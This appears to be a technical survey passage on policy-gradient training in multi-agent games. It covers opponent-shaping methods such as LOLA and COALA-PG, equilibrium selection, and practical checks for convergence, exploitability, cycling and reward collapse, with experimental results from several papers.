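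Suppose a player's chance of cooperating is higher by d after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected. Cooperating lowers the partner's payoff by 1, but the player's response raises it by 2d on average, so the partner's own gradient points towards cooperation whenever d exceeds 1/2. In the example above, an extorter's d is just over 1/2, so two extorters each gain by cooperating with the other as long as both keep d above 1/2.

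In a population of naive and learning-aware agents, the naive learners make it profitable to be responsive, and other responsive agents make it profitable to cooperate. These mixed groups reached cooperation even from near-total defection, while groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting.

Meulemans and colleagues use the same account to explain LOLA, which imagines a naive learner that starts from the other agent's current parameters. After a few imagined updates, that learner still resembles the other LOLA agent, so both pressures are present. After 20 updates, its parameters are far from the other agent's, and only the incentive to extort remains. In experiments, pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they imagined few updates and earned little when they imagined many. A new naive learner trained against one of the 20-update policies learned to cooperate on unfair terms, which confirms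 that the policy was extortionate. These runs assumed a very large step size for the naive learner, either 5 or 10.

### Experiments with sampled gradients

For the sampled version, Meulemans and colleagues used trajectories with 16 parallel lines, each containing 20 episodes of 10 rounds. The agent's recurrent network retained information from all earlier episodes in its line. Against naive learners, COALA-PG agents defected little at first, which taught the learners to cooperate, and then exploited them towards the end. Agents trained with the M-FOS rule defected from the beginning and earned less.

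In the mixed population, three quarters of the opponents were naive. COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other, while agents trained with M-FOS or with separate lines ended up defecting. Without naive opponents, COALA-PG agents defected too. When COALA-PG and M-FOS agents trained together with naive learners, both received a reward of about 0.85 per round, compared with 1 for full cooperation.

The second test was CleanUp-lite, in which two agents harvest apples on a small grid. Apples grow only while a river is clean enough, agents earn nothing for cleaning it, and either agent can zap the other to freeze it for five steps. COALA-PG agents earned more than agents trained with the other methods that don't differentiate through learning, both against naive learners and against each other. The naive learners did more of the cleaning and less zapping, but they also earned more than they did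 when paired with agents trained by the other methods. All these results come from five runs per method in two small two-player games.

### What the longer view costs

The prisoner's dilemma settings indicate how much play this training requires. In training against naive learners only, each update of θ₁ used 128 learners, and each learner played 16 lines of 200 rounds. That is 409,600 rounds per update and about 1.2 billion over the 3,000 updates. Learners also had to restart from one of ten stored policies 384,000 times in total. A simulator can restart learners like this, but a competing firm will not reset its trading program to help a rival train.

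In harder games, untrained learners may need too many episodes to become competent. In the mixed CleanUp-lite runs, each trajectory had only five episodes, so the naive learners started as copies of trained agents.

The estimate also gets noisier, because each score multiplies rewards from many later episodes in many lines. Meulemans and colleagues call the variance of the plain estimate "prohibitively large" and use a critic to reduce it. To measure how much of the gradient came from later episodes, they raised the number of opponents per update to 2,048.

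The COALA-PG paper also deliberately leaves out games between COALA-PG and LOLA agents. The COALA-PG agent would have repeatedly met newly initialized LOLA agents, which could never have observed its slow updates. According to the paper, it would probably have extorted them.

### Later work on learning-aware agents

Several of the same researchers have since argued that the division into naive and learning-aware agents is unnecessary. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent agents on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly drawn fixed policy. Since the agents could not see whom they faced, they learned to infer this from play and adapt within the game.

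This adaptation plays the same role as a naive learner's updates, but it happens within one episode, so an agent's ordinary policy gradient already accounts for it. A standard actor-critic method was enough for cooperation. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed opponents, or told the agents who they were playing, the agents ended in mutual defection. In a separate test, pairs of actor-critic agents that had first learned to extort moved towards cooperation, but in some runs they then fell back to defection.

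*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) studies cooperation that the beneficiary cannot see. Two agents each need the same key to open their own door, and both earn a larger reward if both doors open, but neither sees the other leave the key behind. Ordinary actor-critic agents could learn the task when given their own last action as an input, though with very uneven results. A learning-aware correction made success more consistent. It doesn't use the other agent's policy, but it requires splitting the reward into individual and collective parts.

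Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, object that methods such as COALA-PG hide the learning rule inside a network that needs retraining for every game. They train a separate network to output the policy updates. In matrix games, the network's inputs are the agent's own payoff table and record of play, which includes the opponent's actions. Training uses exact returns that depend on the opponents' policies, but the trained network does not need them. In tournaments across five games, it ranked first on average against methods including some that had access to opponents' policies or parameters.

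### Steering towards a better equilibrium

A gradient that includes others' learning can also change which equilibrium the agents reach. Without LOLA's shaping term, hunters who start with the same probability of Stag learn to hunt stag only if that probability is above 3/4. The shaping term lowers this threshold to about 0.61 with η₂ = 1 and to 1/2 with η₂ = 2.

*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina et al., May 2026) measured this effect with Meta-MAPG, a method that differentiates through several future updates of all the agents. An equilibrium's basin is the set of starting policies from which learning leads to it. Meta-MAPG adds two terms to each agent's own gradient, one for how the agent's current policy affects its own later learning and one for how it affects the other agents' learning. Like LOLA, it needs the other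 agents' policies, rewards and learning rules.

The table gives the share of 100 runs that ended in cooperation.

| Update | Stag hunt | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Own gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning term | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning term | 42% | 32% |
| With both terms | 42% | 37% |

The peer term accounts for nearly all of the gain. Larger steps do not explain it. Scaling up the agent's own gradient to match the size of Meta-MAPG's early updates left the cooperative basin in the stag hunt at 27% of starting points. Giving the correction more weight widened the basin further, to 63% at the highest weight tested.

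The theory supports the result less firmly than the experiments do. Shcherbinin and colleagues prove that the region of guaranteed convergence grows if the correction points towards the desired equilibrium in the area around it, but this doesn't prove that the true basin of attraction is larger. The theorem also assumes an equilibrium at finite parameters, which hunters with logistic policies don't have.

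The peer term can be nonzero at an equilibrium, so keeping it on can make the learners settle away from the equilibria of the actual game. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore fade it out once the agents are in the right basin of attraction, after which the local guarantees of Giannou and colleagues apply. In the stag hunt, fading the term made no measurable difference. The agents cooperated in 42.5% of 80 runs when it faded and 41.25% when it stayed.

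They also tested neural networks against independent PPO, in which each agent runs PPO on its own record. For this test, they simplified the correction and capped it at the length of the ordinary gradient. In a cooking task that two agents can only complete together, the version with the peer term had the highest mean return over 25 runs, at 4.77, compared with 3.10 for independent PPO and 2.71 for the version with both terms. But the median was zero for every version, and a single run with a return of 117 raised the peer-term version's mean from about 0.1 to 4.77. Independent PPO succeeded in four runs, and the version that switched the correction off partway succeeded in none.

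Three further cooperative tasks showed no clear difference between the methods. In a prisoner's dilemma with neural networks, every version tested ended in mutual defection.

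## Judging a training run

A policy gradient update does not show whether the agents have reached an equilibrium, so a developer has to test for one. The tests that take the least compute use numbers the training program already records, while the more informative ones need extra play. All of them are of little use if the gradient estimate is wrong, so the finite-difference test should come first.

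### Reward curves

A reward curve plots an agent's average return against the number of updates. A rising curve shows that the agent is learning something, but what a flat one means depends on the game.

A training run is easier to judge when all the agents share one reward with a known maximum, because each agent can gain at most the difference between the current reward and that maximum. If a team wins 90% of its games, no member can raise the win rate by more than ten percentage points.

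Separate rewards give no such limit. The hunters earn 3 each when both hunt hare and average 3 each at the mixed equilibrium, so a flat curve at 3 is consistent with either. Both hunters' payoffs dip on the way to the hare equilibrium, so a falling curve isn't always a bad sign.

In a zero-sum game, the curve of average return can be almost useless. If one network plays both seats equally often, its average return is zero after every update, however badly it plays. In matching pennies, players whose strategies circle the equilibrium also average about zero over each full cycle, the same as they would earn at the equilibrium. Testing each version against the one before it doesn't help much. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock beats its previous version every time, yet each version loses every round to an opponent who plays the move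 that beats it.

### Gradient size and sampling error

If learning has settled at a point inside the range of possible policies, each agent's own gradient there should be zero. The estimate will never be exactly zero, so the developer has to compare it with its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the single-episode estimates divided by √N for N episodes. At the hunters' starting policies, 100 rounds give an average near −0.25 with a standard error of 0.14. The average is less than two standard errors from zero, so 100 rounds are too few to rule out a zero gradient, even though hunter 1 is far from equilibrium. With 3,300 rounds, the standard error falls to 0.025 and the gradient is clearly nonzero.

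For a network with many parameters, the natural summary is the gradient's squared length, but noise inflates it. Hunter 1's true squared gradient is 0.0625, while squaring an estimate from 100 rounds gives about 0.083 on average. The developer can remove this bias by splitting the batch in half, averaging each half separately, multiplying the two averages entry by entry and adding up the products. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average and leave 0.0625.

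The noise doesn't necessarily shrink as the agents approach an equilibrium. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of it to the equilibrium itself. A single agent's policy usually settles on one action in each state, so the randomness fades, but in matching pennies the players have to keep choosing at random. Every action then has a true advantage of zero, but PPO's usual advantage estimate with λ = 1 is +1 or −1 in each game, even with an exact critic.

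Some methods update the agents one after another on the same batch, reweighting the data to account for earlier agents' policy changes. Le and Ta (2026), in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, construct a game with two actions per agent in which the average squared weight for the m-th agent is at least 1.5^(m−1)/2, or 328 for the seventeenth agent. When they trained 17 agents to control the joints of a simulated humanoid, the variance of the advantage estimate reached a million for agents late in the order. Developers using such a method should compute the standard error for each position in the order, because an average over agents would hide high variance in the later ones.

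A gradient near zero can occur at an equilibrium, but also at a saddle point, at a local optimum, or when a logistic policy has almost stopped choosing one of its actions. The gradient alone is therefore not enough to identify an equilibrium.

### Training a best response

The most direct check measures how much each agent could still gain. Agent i's gain is

Δᵢ = max over πᵢ′ of Jᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

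and a joint policy is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every agent's gain is zero.

At the hunters' starting policies, hunter 1 earns 2.5 on average. It would earn 2 by always choosing Stag and 3 by always choosing Hare, and no mixture of the two would earn more than 3, so the most it can gain by changing its policy is 0.5. When both hunters choose Hare, hunter 1 earns 3 and would earn 0 by switching to Stag, so it has nothing to gain.

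| Joint policy | Hunter 1's return | Hunter 1's best reply | Hunter 1's gain | Hunter 2's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Stag half the time | 2.5 | Hare, 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both always choose Hare | 3 | Hare, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Both choose Stag with probability 3/4 | 3 | Either, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Both always choose Stag | 4 | Stag, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Hunter 1 chooses Stag, hunter 2 Hare | 0 | Hare, 3 | 3 | 1 |

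All three equilibria pass the check, although one gives lower rewards than another and the learners move away from one of them. The check covers only changes by one agent at a time, so it doesn't measure what the hunters could gain by switching to Stag together.

Srinivasan and colleagues add up the gains and call the total NashConv, while Fan and Farina average them and call the result exploitability. In the last row of the table, NashConv is 4, exploitability is 2 and the largest single gain is 3.

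In a large game, the developer has to find the best reply by training:

1. Stop all the agents from learning and save their policies.
2. Play many episodes to estimate agent i's present return.
3. Put a new learner in agent i's place and train it against the frozen policies until its return stops rising.
4. Repeat step 3 from several starting points and keep the best learner.
5. Measure that learner's return on fresh episodes and subtract the return from step 2.
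6. Do the same for every other agent.

The fresh episodes matter because the learner with the best training score probably got it partly through luck. For the hunters, 100 rounds in step 2 give a mean of 2.5 with a standard error of 0.15, which is small enough to detect a gain of 0.5.

Freezing the other agents' policies turns the search into an ordinary single-agent problem, but the new learner may still fail to solve it. The measured gain is therefore a lower bound on the largest possible gain, apart from sampling error. A large measured gain proves that the joint policy is not an equilibrium, but a poor search can produce a small gain even when the policy is not one.

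*GARIP* (2026), a paper on two-player zero-sum games, reports Coin Game results for new PPO agents trained to exploit existing policies. These agents averaged −1.72 against policies from plain self-play and −0.04 against policies from a method that trains against past averages, with spreads of more than 2 over ten seeds. The −1.72 average suggests that some of the agents trained badly. If the two seats are equivalent, a true best reply earns at least zero, because copying the opponent's policy would earn zero on average. The lower score therefore may not mean that plain self-play was harder to exploit.

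Win rates also need a baseline. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a two-player game in which PPO exploiters eventually beat every trained policy more than half the time and won 99% of games against one that had trained without an opponent. It concludes that none of the policies was close to an equilibrium. A 99% rate clearly shows this for one policy, but a rate slightly above 50% would be much weaker evidence, and 50% is the right baseline only when neither seat has an advantage. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) gives the equilibrium value of Abrupt Dark Hex as 0.384 for the first player, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, so the first player wins about 69% of games at equilibrium.

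### Looking for cycles

A large best-response gain can mean that the agents are still improving or that they are cycling through the same policies. The developer can tell which by saving policies throughout the run and checking whether the agents return to earlier ones. For large networks, comparing action probabilities on a fixed set of states is easier than comparing weights, because different weights can produce the same policy.

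Saving policies at regular intervals can hide cycling. In matching pennies with alternating updates and a step size of 0.1, the players circle the equilibrium about once every 63 updates. A developer who saved the policies every 63 updates would see them move by only about 2% of their distance from the equilibrium, and could easily conclude that learning had stopped. Saving at irregular intervals avoids this problem.

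Another sign of a cycle is an average policy that is much harder to exploit than the current one, as in matching pennies. *EMAgnet* (2026) compares the last network from PPO self-play with a running average of its weights. The average was significantly less exploitable in several games, including a biased form of rock-paper-scissors, but not in all of them. Noise in the last few updates could also cause such a gap, so the gap doesn't prove there is a cycle, but it is a reason to look at the saved policies.

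### Pushing the agents off the point

An equilibrium that passes every check so far may still repel the learners. The developer can test this by changing the parameters slightly, restarting learning and seeing whether the agents return to it.

An equilibrium can look stable or unstable depending on the direction of the push. Suppose the hunters are at the mixed equilibrium and learn with exact gradients and a step size of 0.4. If both parameters rise by the same small amount, the displacement doubles about every 13 updates and the hunters move towards Stag. If one parameter rises and the other falls by that amount, the displacement halves about every 12 updates and the hunters return to the equilibrium. A developer who tried only the second push would wrongly conclude that the equilibrium is stable. Several random pushes, each applied to all the agents at once, will almost always include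 some movement in the unstable direction.

The push also has to stand out from the noise. Raising each probability of Stag from 0.75 to 0.76 changes each parameter by about 0.05, but an update from one round of play typically moves a parameter by 0.54. With 10,000 rounds per update, the typical noise drops to 0.005, and the push becomes visible.

This test covers only the neighbourhood of one point, so agents that return to that point after every small push may still have settled on the worse of two stable equilibria, as the hunters do when both hunt hare.

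### Repeated runs

To find out where else learning can lead, the developer has to start new runs from different policies. Changing the random seed is not enough if every run starts from the same policy. For example, hunters that start with a 1/2 probability of hunting stag and have accurate gradients will learn to hunt hare whatever the seed.

A few runs that agree are weak evidence that training reliably ends the same way. If three out of three runs match, the chance of a different outcome could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Ten matching runs out of ten lower that limit to 26%, and it takes 59 out of 59 to get below 5%. For teams, it also helps to pair agents from different runs, since agents from two runs with equal rewards may have learned incompatible conventions.

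### Zero collapse

Several of these checks can give misleading results for the bidding agents studied by Kumar and colleagues. Each episode consists of five auctions against a competitor that always bids 5. The learner earns 10 minus its bid for each win, so bidding just above 5 earns almost 5 per auction and almost 25 per episode. After a collapse, the learner bids below 5, wins nothing and earns zero. Other agents' learning is not the cause, since the competitor never changes.

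If all 50 episodes in a batch lose every auction, the gradient check makes training look perfectly converged when it isn't. REINFORCE without a baseline estimates a gradient of zero, with a measured standard error of zero. But 50 losing episodes are compatible with a chance of up to 5.8% of winning something in an episode, and those rare wins contain all the information about how to improve.

The reward curve helps if the developer keeps all of it. Kumar and colleagues classify a run as collapsed when its average reward reached at least 5 at some point but was below 1 over the last 100 updates. The last part of the curve alone is ambiguous because the learner's reward is also close to zero at the start, when it bids about 10 for something worth 10. The share of auctions it wins distinguishes the two states, since it falls from nearly all at the start to nearly none after a collapse.

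A best-response check can reveal the collapse by training a new learner against the frozen competitor. A learner that starts with bids above 5 can find a return close to 25, while the collapsed policy earns nothing. But one that starts with bids below 5 would get stuck where the collapsed policy did, and the policy would appear to pass the check.

Agents with critics collapse for a further reason. Shortly before the collapse in one run, Kumar and colleagues fixed a state with two auctions left, tried every bid from 0 to 10, and compared the resulting returns with the critic's predictions.

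| Bid | Return measured by playing on | Return implied by the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | About 10 | About 0 |
| Just above 5 | About 15 | About −5 |

The learner had already won one auction, which would pay 10 at the end of the episode whatever it did next. The critic predicted almost none of this payment or of the extra payment from a second win, so its estimates reflected only the cost of winning, and each update lowered the bids. This result comes from a single run, but trying each action in turn is an easy way to check any critic when the agent has only a few actions or one adjustable number.

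Kumar and colleagues prevented the collapse in all 18 REINFORCE runs where they limited the length of every update. Changing the function that produces the bid so that its slope never reaches zero also helped. Neither change corrects a critic that ranks the actions wrongly. With both changes, all three runs with a critic at the largest step size still collapsed after making substantial progress.

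The evidence for a learned baseline is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. With the original network, runs with and without a baseline ended in the same categories at all three fixed step sizes. The baseline made a visible difference only with the smoother bidding function, where it reduced large swings in reward.

### Results with neural networks

Fan and Farina note that PPO has no general convergence theorem for neural network policies, with or without a central critic. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how independent learners behave in games with such policies.

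In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained teams of units to fight StarCraft's built-in AI at its hardest setting. In independent PPO, each unit's critic takes only that unit's observations as input. In MAPPO, the centralised version, the critic takes the full state. After 10 million steps, independent PPO won 80%, 60% and 90% of games on three hard maps, while MAPPO won 0%, 9% and 80%. Both won nearly every game on two easier maps.

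The MAPPO figures came from a separate paper, so some of the gap may come from differences between the two programs. But when Schroeder de Witt and colleagues gave their own critics the full state, performance on hard maps also dropped substantially. Without clipping, the agents did badly on all six maps tested, and a smaller step size did not make up for its absence.

These agents were independent only in a loose sense, because they shared one set of network weights as well as one reward. Sharing weights biased the gradient for the hunters, but it doesn't here, because when all the agents have the same return, adding up their separate estimates gives the correct derivative with respect to the shared weights.

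A few months later, *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reported that, on four cooperative benchmarks including StarCraft, PPO with simple modifications and little tuning was competitive with methods that reuse old data. The two studies suggest that implementation details can matter more than the choice between independent and central critics. Neither study tested agents with opposed interests, since the StarCraft opponent was a fixed program.

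**Games with hidden information.** Rudolph and colleagues tested whether plain policy gradient methods fail in zero-sum games with hidden information, as many researchers believed they would because of cycling. They used five games: Liar's Dice, and versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which the players cannot see each other's moves. The games have between 6 and 27 million distinct situations in which a player may have to choose. Software can calculate the exact best response in about a minute, so the results don't depend on training an exploiter.

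Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms. PPO and two of its relatives, PPG and magnetic mirror descent (MMD), are ordinary policy gradient methods. Three others adapt older game-solving methods to neural networks, and the last, R-NaD, is a policy gradient method designed for such games. They first tried 50 settings of each algorithm on each game, with three seeds per setting, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then reran the five best settings for each algorithm and game with ten new seeds, for another 1,750 runs. Each run lasted 10 million steps.

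The three ordinary methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were about equal. R-NaD and one of the older approaches came close in some games. Another older approach, PSRO, which builds up a collection of best responses, did badly. Nine in ten of its settings had an exploitability above 0.72 in each of the four board games, on a scale where 1 is the worst.

Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier work may have found PPO weak partly because it used too little entropy regularisation. In their runs, changing the entropy coefficient alone could change exploitability drastically. Coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results, while the defaults in seven popular software libraries lie between 0 and 0.01.

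Rudolph and colleagues caution against generalizing too far, since four of the five games are similar, each of the older approaches had only one representative, and all the algorithms still seemed to be improving at 10 million steps. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) adds that these games require little or no search for rare rewards. They would therefore not expose a failure like zero collapse.

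In 2026, Fan and Farina repeated the exact measurement on three of the games, using a different network and training each run for about 4 million games. The table gives the average exploitability for one common setting.

| Method | Abrupt Dark Hex | Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | Liar's Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 0.138 | 0.120 | 0.111 |
| MAPPO | 0.125 | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| MMD | 0.139 | 0.120 | 0.115 |
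| PPG | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.116 |
| VRPO | 0.079 | 0.090 | 0.092 |

An exploitability of 0.111 in Liar's Dice means that a perfect opponent who knew the policy and played both seats equally often would win about 56% of games. The policy is respectable but not an equilibrium. Discounted CFR, which works through the whole game tree instead of learning from samples, reached an exploitability of about 0.001 or less in all four board games of the 2025 study. Independent PPO and MAPPO have similar results in the table, unlike on the hard StarCraft maps, so the central critic made little difference at this setting.

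Fan and Farina's own method, VRPO, has a central critic that estimates the value of each action, so it can average over the players' future choices instead of sampling them. They report that VRPO's exploitability is more than 15% below every other method's, but its lead shrinks to about 9%, 14% and 3% in the three games when each method uses its best tested amount of regularisation. With the least regularisation tested, VRPO was the worst of the five methods in every game.

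Researchers can't calculate exploitability in larger games, so they use matches against known programs instead. VRPO beat the previous best program at Dou Dizhu, a three-player card game. In two-player no-limit poker, it won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the program Slumbot over a million hands. A policy that beats one opponent could still lose badly to another. The policies in these matches also differed from the ones in training, because Fan and Farina averaged the network weights over many updates and made the action choices less random.

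**Language-model agents.** The same checks apply to language models trained by policy gradient, but they take more compute. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, the agents share one reward, and each update treats the other agents' parameters as fixed. If that reward is 1 when the team solves the task and 0 otherwise, the share of unsolved tasks is an upper bound on what any one model could still gain. A tighter bound would require another training run for each model, with all the others frozen.
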